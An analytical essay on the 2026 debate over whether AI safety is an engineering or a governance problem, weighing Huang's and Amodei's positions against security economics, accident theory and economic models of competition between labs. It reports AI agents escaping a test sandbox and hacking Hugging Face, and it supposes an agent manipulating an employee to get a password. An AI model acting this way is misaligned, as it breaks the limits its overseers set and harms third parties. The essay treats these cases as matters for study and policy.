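# Is AI Safety an Engineering Problem or a Governance Problem? The Evidence on Safety and Speed

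## The dispute and its terms

AI safety means keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or behaviour that their makers did not intend. In September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies disagreed in public about how to do this. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, called safety an engineering problem that companies should handle by building carefully, testing, and not releasing what they do not trust. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered that the engineering is falling behind and that the models themselves have to improve more slowly. They disagree about frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time, not about AI software in general.

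### What Huang said

On 15 September, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, interviewed each man during the same keynote at Dreamforce, the company's annual San Francisco conference. Amodei argued for slowing down. Huang later told the audience that the industry needed no new laws or regulations, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. According to Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026), he reasoned that AI, though complicated, is still a computing system. He rejected an OpenAI safety researcher's description of it as a kind of alien mind. He argued that because people built AI, they can control it under existing laws.

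Huang drew a rule for companies from this: if you are not confident in a product's functionality, capability or safety, "then don't release it", as Business Today quoted him. He said market forces already push companies that way, and he called the choice between speed and safe products a false one. He wanted companies to move as fast as they can but pause if they sense that they are losing control of development, which ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) also recorded.

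Huang had said most of this before. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) quoted him as saying "Warning is good, scaring is less good". In July, he dismissed talk of the end of humanity as "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* and suggested that some companies wanted the government to write regulations to their advantage.

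Huang spoke to CBS three days after Dreamforce. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had claimed that AI developers sincerely believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasted this with his advice, weeks earlier, that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are reasonably consistent, since someone can put extinction by 2030 at zero and still want a laboratory that has lost control of a product to stop. Huang was more specific about law than he had been on stage, saying that existing American law on product liability and unauthorised entry covers the harms in question and that the authorities should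 apply it first. When CBS News asked why Americans should trust him, given Nvidia's incentives, he applied the market argument to his own company, saying its value would fall if the industry's products were unsafe.

Huang's most detailed remarks came in an interview with Ezra Klein, which The New York Times published on 23 September. Much of it concerned an incident in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI model-hosting platform now owned by Nvidia. According to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, Huang saw two engineering problems in the incident. One was containment, or keeping a model under test from affecting anything outside the test. The other was alignment, or getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, by means they accept. Huang described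 alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits.

Huang then went further than "don't release it", saying that if the laboratories claimed they could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*, his reasons were that the harm to humanity would be too great and that the companies would face civil and perhaps criminal liability. When Klein raised a letter from more than 1,300 laboratory employees about the competitive pressure on each company, Huang did not accept the premise. "These are companies with agency", he said, and a company that believes a product is unsafe is free not to launch it. By Dina's account, he also said it was new to him for company heads to seek exemptions from competition and liability rules so that they could slow down.

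He did, however, endorse the letter's call for third-party safety auditors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* also reports him as saying that he is not against laws and regulations, only against what he called "the distraction". His Dreamforce remark about new laws therefore sounds more absolute than his view, which seems to be that the authorities should use existing laws before anyone writes new ones.

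Huang then resigned his position at Nvidia on 12 November, following reports about his personal relationships, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). On 1 December he answered questions from House committee leaders behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours, and on 3 December he testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee. Lawmakers questioned him about Nvidia chips reaching China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the subject of the Senate hearing as oversight of export controls. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), which calls him president and chief executive, quotes him telling the senators that "the U.S. government sets policy".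 He was talking about exports, so it would be a stretch to read the remark as a change of mind about AI safety laws.

### The opposing view

Amodei argues that a model's capabilities (what it can do, whether or not anyone allows it to) are improving faster than the means of making it safe, so the gap between the two grows with each generation. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier capabilities without stopping it, so that safety research has time to mature. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'* reports that OpenAI conceded part of Amodei's premise in the same week as Huang's remarks, acknowledging that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed indefinitely. Amodei's side also argues that no company can slow down alone, because its rivals would take its customers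 and build the dangerous models anyway. If that is right, telling each company to use its own judgement does not solve the problem, and the slowing has to come by agreement or by law. The newsletter thezvi reported in early December that Amodei had followed his first essay on pacing with a second, which sets out five things that legislation should contain.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which has a market value of $5.3 trillion according to CBS News, sells the chips that companies need to develop AI faster. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI could gain from rules that entrench the leading companies. TechSpot described an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement among leading laboratories to slow development, which the plaintiffs call self-serving.

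### Three claims that are often run together

Huang's remarks contain three claims, and it is easy to accept or reject them as a bundle:

1. Speed and safety are compatible. A company can improve its models quickly and also make them safe.
2. Testing and withholding are enough. If every company tests its models before release and holds back the ones it does not trust, the public has adequate protection.
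3. No new law is needed. Market forces and existing liability law already give companies sufficient reason to behave this way.

Compatibility can be true while the other two claims are false. A company might have a badly isolated test environment, so that its agents keep getting out and its engineers lose weeks cleaning up and have to rerun the spoiled tests. If it builds a better sandbox (an isolated computing environment for tests), testing goes faster and fewer agents escape, as Huang would predict.

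Suppose the company then trains a stronger model that can also escape the new sandbox, and during testing this model does $50 million of damage to other firms' servers. The company had not released the model and perhaps never would have, but withholding a model doesn't prevent harm that happens before the release decision. Suppose also that an even better sandbox, which would have prevented the damage, would have cost $20 million, and that the victims can trace and prove only $5 million of their losses. Preventing the damage was worth it for society but not for the company, even with liability law working normally. The remaining $45 million is external harm, meaning harm to people other than the company and its customers. A law requiring stronger containment could close that gap. This example is consistent with the claim that speed and safety are compatible.

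Huang's rule that a company should hold back products it does not trust also fails when the company wrongly trusts a faulty product. Infobae set his remarks beside a 2024 failure at CrowdStrike, a security-software firm, that crashed computers and disrupted thousands of flights. The failure happened even though CrowdStrike had strong commercial reasons to ship software that worked.

Conversely, a critic of Huang could prove that the trade-off between speed and safety is real without showing that governments should act. Safety might slow companies down badly and still require no new statute, if customers and courts already penalized carelessness.

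### Slowing, withholding and regulating

Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. In a restricted release, the company gives access only to selected users or blocks some of the model's capabilities. Withholding means not releasing a finished model, or delaying its release. All three concern a model that already exists, whereas slowing development means training the next model later or making it a smaller advance on the last one.

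A company can withhold a model without slowing development. The model still sits on the company's servers, where thieves can steal it, it might get out during a test, and employees can use it to help build its successor. A company can also develop models slowly and release every one it finishes.

A separate distinction is who makes the decision. A company practises voluntary restraint when it slows, pauses or withholds without being legally required to, and several companies can do this together. The table combines the two distinctions.

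| | One company decides | Companies agree | A law requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | It pauses training that it cannot contain | They slow capability improvement together | Developers may not build certain systems, or must be able to shut them down |
| **Release** | It does not ship a product it distrusts | They all adopt the same test before release | A model must pass an evaluation before the public can use it |

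Most of Huang's advice belongs in the column where one company decides. Amodei's proposal concerns development, and he wants agreement or law because he thinks leaving the decision to a single company is unstable. An agreement among competitors raises legal problems because antitrust law restricts deals between rivals that limit competition. Third-party auditors, whom Huang supports, could appear in any column. They might do pre-release evaluation, testing a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before outsiders get it, or go deeper as embedded evaluators with continuing, employee-like access to the company.

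Regulating AI development does not necessarily slow it. *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够*, a Chinese-language article by 鲍 from the time of Huang's Dreamforce appearance, describes two proposals in the US Congress that differ sharply on this. Senator Bernie Sanders and others want to halt the development and deployment of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until federal safety-review rules are ready. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to restrict, pause or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system showed signs of escaping control with catastrophic results. A developer could meet that requirement without slowing its work. Opposing all new laws means rejecting both proposals, although the arguments against a halt barely apply to a shutdown requirement.

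The off switch also bears on Huang's remark about shutting the laboratories down, which was about development, not release. He cited the damage to humanity and the companies' liability, but liability mostly comes after the damage. Closing a laboratory beforehand without its consent requires someone with the authority to order it, and it is at least debatable whether existing American law gives anyone that authority. If his condition were ever met, Huang might want something like the power in the bill.

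### When the trade-off is false

A trade-off exists when someone can get more of one good only by giving up some of another. Economists draw the limit of what is achievable as an efficiency frontier, the set of combinations from which nobody can increase one good without reducing the other. (The term is unrelated to "frontier model".) Whether Huang is right to call speed against safety a false choice depends on whether a company is on the frontier or inside it.

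Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort, including both staff time and computing, to use over three months. Let *c* be the effort that goes usefully into capability and *s* the effort that goes usefully into safety. Then *c* + *s* cannot exceed 100, and the frontier is the line *c* + *s* = 100.

A wasteful developer gets *c* = 50 and *s* = 20, and loses the other 30 units to failed training runs, duplicated tests and cleaning up after leaky sandboxes. If it eliminates the waste, it can increase both, to *c* = 65 and *s* = 35, without choosing between speed and safety. It is then on the frontier and has to choose, because reaching *s* = 45 means accepting *c* = 55. The capability, computing, time or usefulness that a company gives up to make a model safer is often called the alignment tax, which in this case is 10 units of capability work.

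Better methods can push the frontier outward. Suppose a new automated test doubles what each unit of safety effort achieves, so that the limit becomes *c* + *s*/2 = 100, with *s* measured by what a unit used to achieve. The efficient developer can then go from 65 capability and 35 safety to 70 and 60. It again gets more of both and again reaches a limit where more safety means less capability, though each unit of safety now reduces capability by half as much as before. Over several years of good research, speed and safety might rise together, even though a company at the limit still has to choose between them on any given day. I suspect a fair amount of the argument between the two camps arises because one is considering progress over several years and the other is considering the choice a company faces at a given moment.

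A larger budget also moves the frontier, and Huang's figures can be used to estimate how far. In Dina's account, he told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, that most AI laboratories put 80% into capability, and that he expects their balance to flip. On a fixed budget of 100 units, a flip would cut capability work from 80 units to 20, which is a drastic slowdown. A laboratory would need a budget of 400 units to keep capability work at 80 units with only a fifth of the total. Huang also said that the computing used for evaluation could grow tenfold. If all 20 units now spent outside capability counted as evaluation, they would grow to 200, bringing the total to 280, with 71% spent on evaluation. His forecast is consistent, but on these numbers a company would avoid the slowdown by spending 2.8 times as much.

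The choice can also be false without any waste or extra money, because some safety work makes the product better. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made this point in Business Today, predicting that "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". An agent that ignores instructions is of little use to a customer, so work on making it follow them counts towards both *c* and *s*. The overlap covers the kinds of safety that customers notice and pay for. Stopping a model from helping a customer attack a stranger's computers, for example, adds little to the product's value to that customer.

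How close the leading laboratories are to the frontier is an empirical question. Competition gives them strong reasons to eliminate waste in capability work, which suggests that the easy gains there are mostly gone. But Huang concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that testers need to isolate their agents properly, and if he is right, at least one of the best-funded companies in the industry still had easy safety improvements to make in its test environments.

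## Arguments that safety is an engineering problem, and that it is a governance problem

A problem belongs to engineering when there is a specification, a way to check the system against it, and a builder who can fix the faults found. The specification must state what the system must and must not do, precisely enough that two inspectors would agree on whether the system meets it. A test environment that lets agents out onto the internet looks like a textbook engineering fault, because engineers can write down what the environment has to prevent, attack it to see whether it holds, and repair the holes they find.

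The break-in at Hugging Face also involved problems that no technical fix would solve. OpenAI decided to run the test, Hugging Face suffered the damage, and Hugging Face presumably had no way to inspect the test environment beforehand. A problem is a governance problem to the extent that the people who make the decisions are different from the people who bear the harm, and those who bear the harm cannot check what the decision-makers tell them.

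A problem can be both an engineering problem and a governance problem, but some are almost entirely one or the other. If a company's software crashes only the company's own machines, the problem is nearly all engineering. How much flood risk a town should accept from an upstream dam is nearly all governance, because even perfect knowledge of the dam would not answer the question. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) calls such questions trans-scientific, a term from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Engineers can inform a decision about acceptable risk but cannot settle it, because it is also moral and political. Most safety specifications contain such a decision, often as a number. An engineer can check that agents escape in fewer than one test in a million, but someone else has to justify that threshold.

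### The engineering case

Huang described the break-in as two failures, one of containment and one of alignment. He had explained some of his reasoning at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September, the day before Dreamforce. Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ* reports that he separated AI incidents that people can observe, reproduce and fix from hypotheses about the destruction of civilisation. Engineers can check whether a repair worked by trying to reproduce the fault. Huang wanted test environments, independent evaluation and layers of monitoring comparable to audits in other industries. He thought more testing was more practical than suspending development over dangers that nobody has properly quantified.

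Containment fits this picture well. "The agent reaches no machine outside the test" is a clear specification, and a hired hacker can check whether it holds. Alignment fits less well if it means putting some routes off limits, as Huang told Klein, because the developer has to list every such route before the agent finds an unlisted one. If the list forbids stealing a password, the agent might persuade an employee to type it in. Huang's way of sorting the risks also has a gap, because a bad enough fault only has to happen once, and nobody would want to reproduce it.

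The day after Dreamforce, the Center for Data Innovation published a fuller argument, *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), by Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. Castro was responding partly to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Castro objects that no historical record or empirical model could produce such a number. He argues that extinction requires a chain of events in which an AI becomes vastly more capable, acquires objectives that conflict with human interests, gains autonomy and resources, evades detection and containment, and then overcomes any remaining physical and institutional obstacles.

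The length of the chain alone doesn't show that the outcome is unlikely. If each of the five links has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 3% chance, but that rises to about 10% at 63% per link and 59% at 90%. The argument therefore depends on how likely each link is, and Castro's evidence on that was already slightly out of date. He wrote that researchers had demonstrated pieces of the chain in controlled settings, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had left the controlled setting and entered a real company's systems. He also compares the fear of extinction to the old worry that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a black hole. Physicists could answer that worry by pointing to cosmic rays, which have been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, but there is no comparable natural experiment for AI.

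Castro argues more convincingly that AI can become less dangerous as it becomes more capable. A more capable AI could do more damage, but it could also be better at recognising dangerous actions, following constraints and detecting attacks. It could give researchers better tools for finding vulnerabilities, testing safeguards and working out what happens inside a model, so limiting capability would limit those tools too. He concludes that the evidence does not establish that capability growth inevitably makes AI harder to control. The word "inevitably" makes this claim easy to defend, but the case for slowing down requires only that control is likely to lag for a few years. Castro's claim about better tools is also a forecast, and he does not require the empirical basis for it that he requires from Hubinger.

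Castro objects most strongly to bans. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) quotes him calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake", while ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) reports that he favours incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. A useful audit requires an auditor whom the company cannot turn away, so his engineering case already includes some governance.

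Some people on the governance side also think safety and speed are compatible. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that making AI development safer does not have to slow it down. They conclude that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term and adopt policies that reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. Huang starts from much the same premise but concludes that no new law is needed.

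### Does an AI model have a specification?

The most concrete part of the engineering case is the comparison Dina reported between the 80% of effort that Nvidia puts into verification and the 80% that the laboratories put into capability. Both figures are Huang's estimates, and "effort" could mean staff, money or computing. The figures also count different things. Verifying a chip largely means checking that it computes correctly. A laboratory is similarly checking that its product works when it measures whether a new model writes better code, but it would probably count this as capability work. If laboratories counted as Nvidia does, their share of verification might be well above 20%.

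A bigger difficulty is that a laboratory has no complete definition of correct behavior to verify its model against. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Engineers can still verify the circuit, because arithmetic defines the right answer for every pair and they can prove mathematically that the circuit gives it. A language model accepts any text, and for most texts nothing defines the right answer. Developers publish long documents about how their models should behave, but careful readers can disagree about how to apply them to hard cases.

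Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the right answer sometimes depends on information the model doesn't have. Suppose someone asks a model for an email that warns a colleague about an urgent deadline and tells him to open the attachment. This is ordinary office work if the attachment is a spreadsheet, but phishing if it is malware. The text of the email could be the same in both cases, so a developer could rule out phishing only by making the model refuse to write emails. They make a similar argument about general biology questions and about accurate news summaries that a propagandist later puts in a misleading context. A larger system may still have a usable specification. For example, an email scanner can inspect the attachment, and engineers can measure how much malware it catches.

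They limit the argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents. They also make an exception for material such as child sexual abuse images, which is harmful however it is used. The focus on misuse matters because the attack on Hugging Face did not involve a malicious user. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, objects to blanket rules and argues that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the system or setting around it. This seems right, since an agent that won't attack strangers' computers is safer in nearly every setting, including an insecure sandbox.

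Engineers can also get a specification by limiting what the product can do. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". Engineers can verify this limit completely, however clever the model inside the system is. But the leading laboratories sell agents that write code and operate other software, and restrictions this tight would remove most of what their customers pay for.

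A model can lack a specification without being dangerous. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares a metal rod that meets a safety standard for cars with an identical rod for which no standard exists. The car is equally safe with either rod, but using the second would be foolish. Similarly, a laboratory without a standard can be confident in its model for poor reasons and have no way of noticing.

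Nvidia verifies so much because a manufacturer cannot patch a faulty circuit as easily as software, and a bad batch leaves it with worthless stock and angry customers. Nvidia decides how much to verify and bears heavy losses if it verifies too little, so the correctness of its chips is hardly a governance problem. Laboratories that put only 20% into verification may be less mature as engineers, which seems to be Huang's view. Or they may be responding sensibly to a situation in which much of the harm would fall on other people.

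### The governance case

People in computer security had a similar argument 25 years ago. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives caused at least as much of the insecurity as technical weakness did. He was responding to the common view that better access controls, firewalls and evaluation tools would solve the problem.

Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, drew his best evidence from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively, and so had much less fraud. The sample is only four countries,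 which also differ in other ways, but it is hard to blame the fraud on a shortage of engineering when the banks that spent less were better protected.

Anderson explained release dates in the same way. Software markets often reward the first company to gain many users, because users attract developers, developers attract more users, and switching is expensive. He considered it perfectly rational in such a market to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". This argument may apply less to AI, since many customers can probably switch models more easily than Windows users could switch operating systems in 2001.

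The problem is worse when buyers cannot judge quality. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer $2,000, so the owners of good cars refuse to sell. Only bad cars remain on the market, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a laboratory that takes more care than its rivals has trouble charging for that care if customers cannot see the difference.

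The usual remedy is independent evaluation, such as the third-party audits that Huang supports, but Anderson had seen this fail when vendors paid for it. Under the American Orange Book scheme, the government evaluated products that it planned to rely on. A later European scheme made vendors pay for evaluation, and the international Common Criteria kept that rule, which gave vendors a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria cases and found the approach unsatisfactory in all of them, although disputed cases are where failures are most likely to show up. He and Tyler Moore later wrote that some schemes were so badly managed that approved products were less secure than random ones, in a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). The usefulness of the audits Huang supports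 could therefore depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

One of Anderson's arguments would hold even if everyone had good incentives. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his assumptions imply the figures used here, which are worse for the defender.) An agent probing its sandbox is in the attacker's position. The defender can avoid this problem by making the security-critical part small enough to check completely, and a sandbox with no network connection comes close to this. Anderson doubted that software companies would accept such a design, because it would make their platforms harder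 for developers to use. A laboratory that wants to test how agents behave on the internet has a similar reason to keep the connection.

Anderson did not think regulation could eliminate perverse incentives, because he expected businesses and governments to create two new ones for every one that regulators removed. His approach caught on, and his *Security Economics* (2012) describes a field that had begun to influence policy.

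Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questions the division between engineering and governance. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), her book on accidents in complex systems, treats safety as a control problem. A system's designers identify the constraints it must obey, and an accident happens when nothing adequately enforces them. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, had to control its descent speed, but its software mistook sensor noise for a sign that it had reached the surface. Controls can be physical barriers, maintenance procedures or social controls, which for Leveson include management, regulation, culture and self-interest. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* summarises the result as a hierarchy that runs from the regulator and the board through management to the operator and the equipment, with instructions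 and feedback at every level.

On this account a regulator is part of the safety engineering, so Leveson could agree with Huang that safety is an engineering problem but disagree with him about new laws. She also explains how sensible individual choices can produce a bad overall result. If every aircraft takes its own best route, too many may reach a busy airport at once, and air traffic control exists partly to prevent this. Amodei similarly says that each laboratory may be acting reasonably given what the others are doing.

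Nvidia's troubles over exports show that verifying a product is little guide to the controls around it, since a chip can pass every test of its arithmetic and still reach the wrong buyer. After the company's general counsel testified to two House committees in December, Representative Brian Mast said that Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast is a critic, but Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, himself told senators the next day that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics".

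Narayanan and Kapoor add that a developer may prefer not to find out whether hackers can use its model. If it discovers that they can and that it has no way to stop them, it must either withhold the model or admit that it is knowingly releasing a hacking tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead red teaming, which means attacking a system to discover what it could be used for, though they warn that third parties have funders and interests too.

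None of this is an argument for slowing AI down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under control without drastic policy interventions, and that interventions designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Anderson and Leveson, in the works above, were writing about other systems. Their arguments support changing who decides, who pays and who checks. The case for slowing AI down would also require showing that safety work cannot keep up with capability.

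### Carlsmith's three factors

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, offers a way of putting the two cases together. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three factors that determine whether people can develop advanced AI safely:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves.
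- Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

A made-up example shows how they interact. Suppose a single scale measures both how capable models are and how capable a model developers can handle safely, and both start at 100. Capability rises by 10 points a month and safe handling by 6, so after five months they stand at 150 and 130. Huang and Castro would want safety work to speed up until it also gains 10 points a month, while Amodei would want capability growth to slow to 6. Either change would stop the gap from growing, but neither would close it. Risk evaluation determines when developers notice the gap. If tests cannot detect a gap smaller than 15 points, developers will have no evidence of it for nearly four months.

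The choice between engineering and governance looks much less stark in these terms, because faster safety progress reduces the need for restraint, and restraint gives safety researchers more time. Carlsmith is enthusiastic about using AI systems to do safety research, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he points out that even automated researchers need time. Huang also accepts a version of each factor. He wants better containment and much more evaluation, and he would shut down laboratories that cannot contain their experiments.

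The remaining disagreement is about how fast safety can progress and who should decide whether to slow AI development. Carlsmith wants society to build the means of restraint in advance, in case stronger evidence of danger appears. Huang would leave the decision to each company, with existing law as a backstop. Carlsmith argues that if opponents of restraint admit that humanity's survival might realistically depend on it, their position in those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". Castro can avoid this conclusion by denying that such scenarios are realistic, but then the dispute is again about forecasts.

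Carlsmith is much less confident that restraint would work in practice. Frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. Improvements in algorithms are harder to monitor, and as they accumulate, any computing outside the controls becomes more powerful. An international body that approved each further step might need access to the companies' secrets. Restraint could also concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Monitoring is partly a technical problem, so a governance solution can fail if the engineering it needs is missing.

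### A known fault before a launch date

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. *Engineering a Safer World* describes what people at NASA and its contractors already knew. Data from earlier flights showed gas getting past the O-rings and eroding them, and engineers worried about how the rings would behave in cold weather. People had also long known that the second O-ring did not provide real redundancy, but nobody had put this in the database at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and those who made the launch decision did not know it.

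The joint was a tractable engineering problem. It had a clear specification, to keep the gas in, and measurements showed that it was failing to meet it, so engineers could look for a better design. Engineering explains why the joint failed better than it explains why NASA launched anyway. Under Huang's rule, NASA should not have launched without confidence in the product. But the rule addresses the company as "you" and doesn't specify whose confidence counts. Some engineers lacked that confidence, while the people with the power to decide had not seen an important reason for doubt.

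Anderson would look at incentives, since the managers would not be flying on the Shuttle and the programme had reasons to keep to its schedule. Dulac and colleagues quote an account of the pressure on NASA to justify the Shuttle's cost, according to which more missions helped to bring in funding but left less time for maintenance and testing. This explains the hurry, but NASA lost a spacecraft and much of its reputation, so the decision-makers bore a good deal of the harm. Incentives alone also do not explain why a known weakness was missing from a database.

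Leveson's account is strongest on that point because it treats the missing entry and the flawed flight reviews as control failures in their own right, alongside the O-ring. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context also helps, since the engineers were concerned about cold weather and the same ring might have held on a warmer day.

NASA may sometimes have been justified in launching the Shuttle with a known fault. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time the Shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers, which allowed it to fly with unresolved problems, compared with just over 4,000 components in the most critical categories. Foam had been coming off the external tank for two decades before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Every attempt to fix it had failed, so NASA had to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Similarly, developers routinely release frontier models with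 weaknesses that nobody knows how to remove.

In Carlsmith's terms, NASA had the evidence it needed about *Challenger*'s O-rings but did not get it to the people who could exercise restraint. Restraint would have been fairly simple, because NASA could have postponed the launch on its own authority and no rival was about to fly a shuttle with the same O-rings. Postponing would have set back its schedule and perhaps reduced its funding. An AI laboratory that delays a model to fix a fault, however, may see a competitor release one with the same fault.

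## Economic models of when companies hold back and when they race

Economists study this kind of pressure with models of what companies would do under certain assumptions about their gains and losses. A model can show what would have to be true for market forces to be enough, as Huang claims, and which assumption a given warning about racing depends on, but it can't show that real laboratories behave this way. The simplest case is one company with no rival, which was roughly NASA's position.

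### One company with a limit on what it can lose

Suppose a company has finished a model and would gain $0.6 billion by releasing it now instead of doing another year of safety work. There is a 1% chance that the model causes $200 billion of harm to other people. If courts could make the company pay for all of it, its expected loss would be 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, and it would wait. But if the company has only $50 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is then $0.5 billion, so it releases the model, even though the expected harm to other people is still $2 billion.

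The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in the 1980s. A judgment is a court's order to pay, and a company is "proof" against any part it lacks the assets to pay. The company in the example has judged the risk correctly and hidden nothing.

The same limit affects how much a company spends on safety. A test that cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% saves society an expected $1 billion and the company an expected $0.25 billion. If the test costs $0.4 billion, the company skips it.

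Besides lawsuits, Huang's market argument relies on customers leaving and share prices falling when products turn out to be dangerous. The $50 billion already includes those losses. It is everything the company has, including the value of its future sales, so the company cannot lose more than that. Market forces work much better on harms that a company can survive. If the danger were a 20% chance of $5 billion in harm, the company would face the full expected loss of $1 billion and hold the model back without any new law.

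The leading AI companies are richer than the one in the example. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations. A company worth $2 trillion could in principle pay $200 billion in damages, although its valuation would probably collapse just when the victims needed the money. Harms in the trillions would again exceed what the company could pay, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

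High valuations also create pressure to move fast. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, which the laboratories have to earn back by outpacing competitors. Her evidence is forecasts and the opinions of industry insiders, which show that the pressure exists but not how often it overrides caution. She also gives the counter-argument that companies face civil or criminal liability for unsafe products. Criminal liability could matter more, because an executive can't avoid prison by letting the company go bankrupt.

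Compulsory insurance would solve the problem in this example. An insurer covering the full $200 billion would charge at least $2 billion for a 1% risk, and the company would rather wait than pay that. But it would be hard to find an insurer that has $200 billion and can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk for a kind of accident that has never happened.

Releasing may still be better for society in this example, because the company's customers may benefit too. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a single company chooses the best release date for society only if the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does, equals the benefit to customers divided by the company's profit. Here the harm ratio is 150/50, or 3, so customers would have to gain three times the company's $0.6 billion profit, or $1.8 billion. Society would then gain $2.4 billion in total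 against an expected harm of $2 billion, so releasing would be worthwhile. If customers gained only $0.6 billion, the company would still release, even though society would lose on balance. A company that captures little of the benefit it creates but pays for most of the harm would be too cautious.

### Two companies and a test that takes time

Choi and colleagues then add a second company. Each company can release its model in the first of two periods or spend that period on beta testing. Whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market later. If a released model turns out to be unsafe, the company can withdraw it and stop the harm.

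In a simplified case, the test is perfect, so a company that waits will know whether its model is safe. Releasing an untested model costs a company an expected $1 billion, because the model might be dangerous. If only one company releases without waiting, it takes $2 billion of later profit from the other. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, relative to both companies waiting.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases untested |
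|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | 0 | −2 |
| **Company releases untested** | +1 | −1 |

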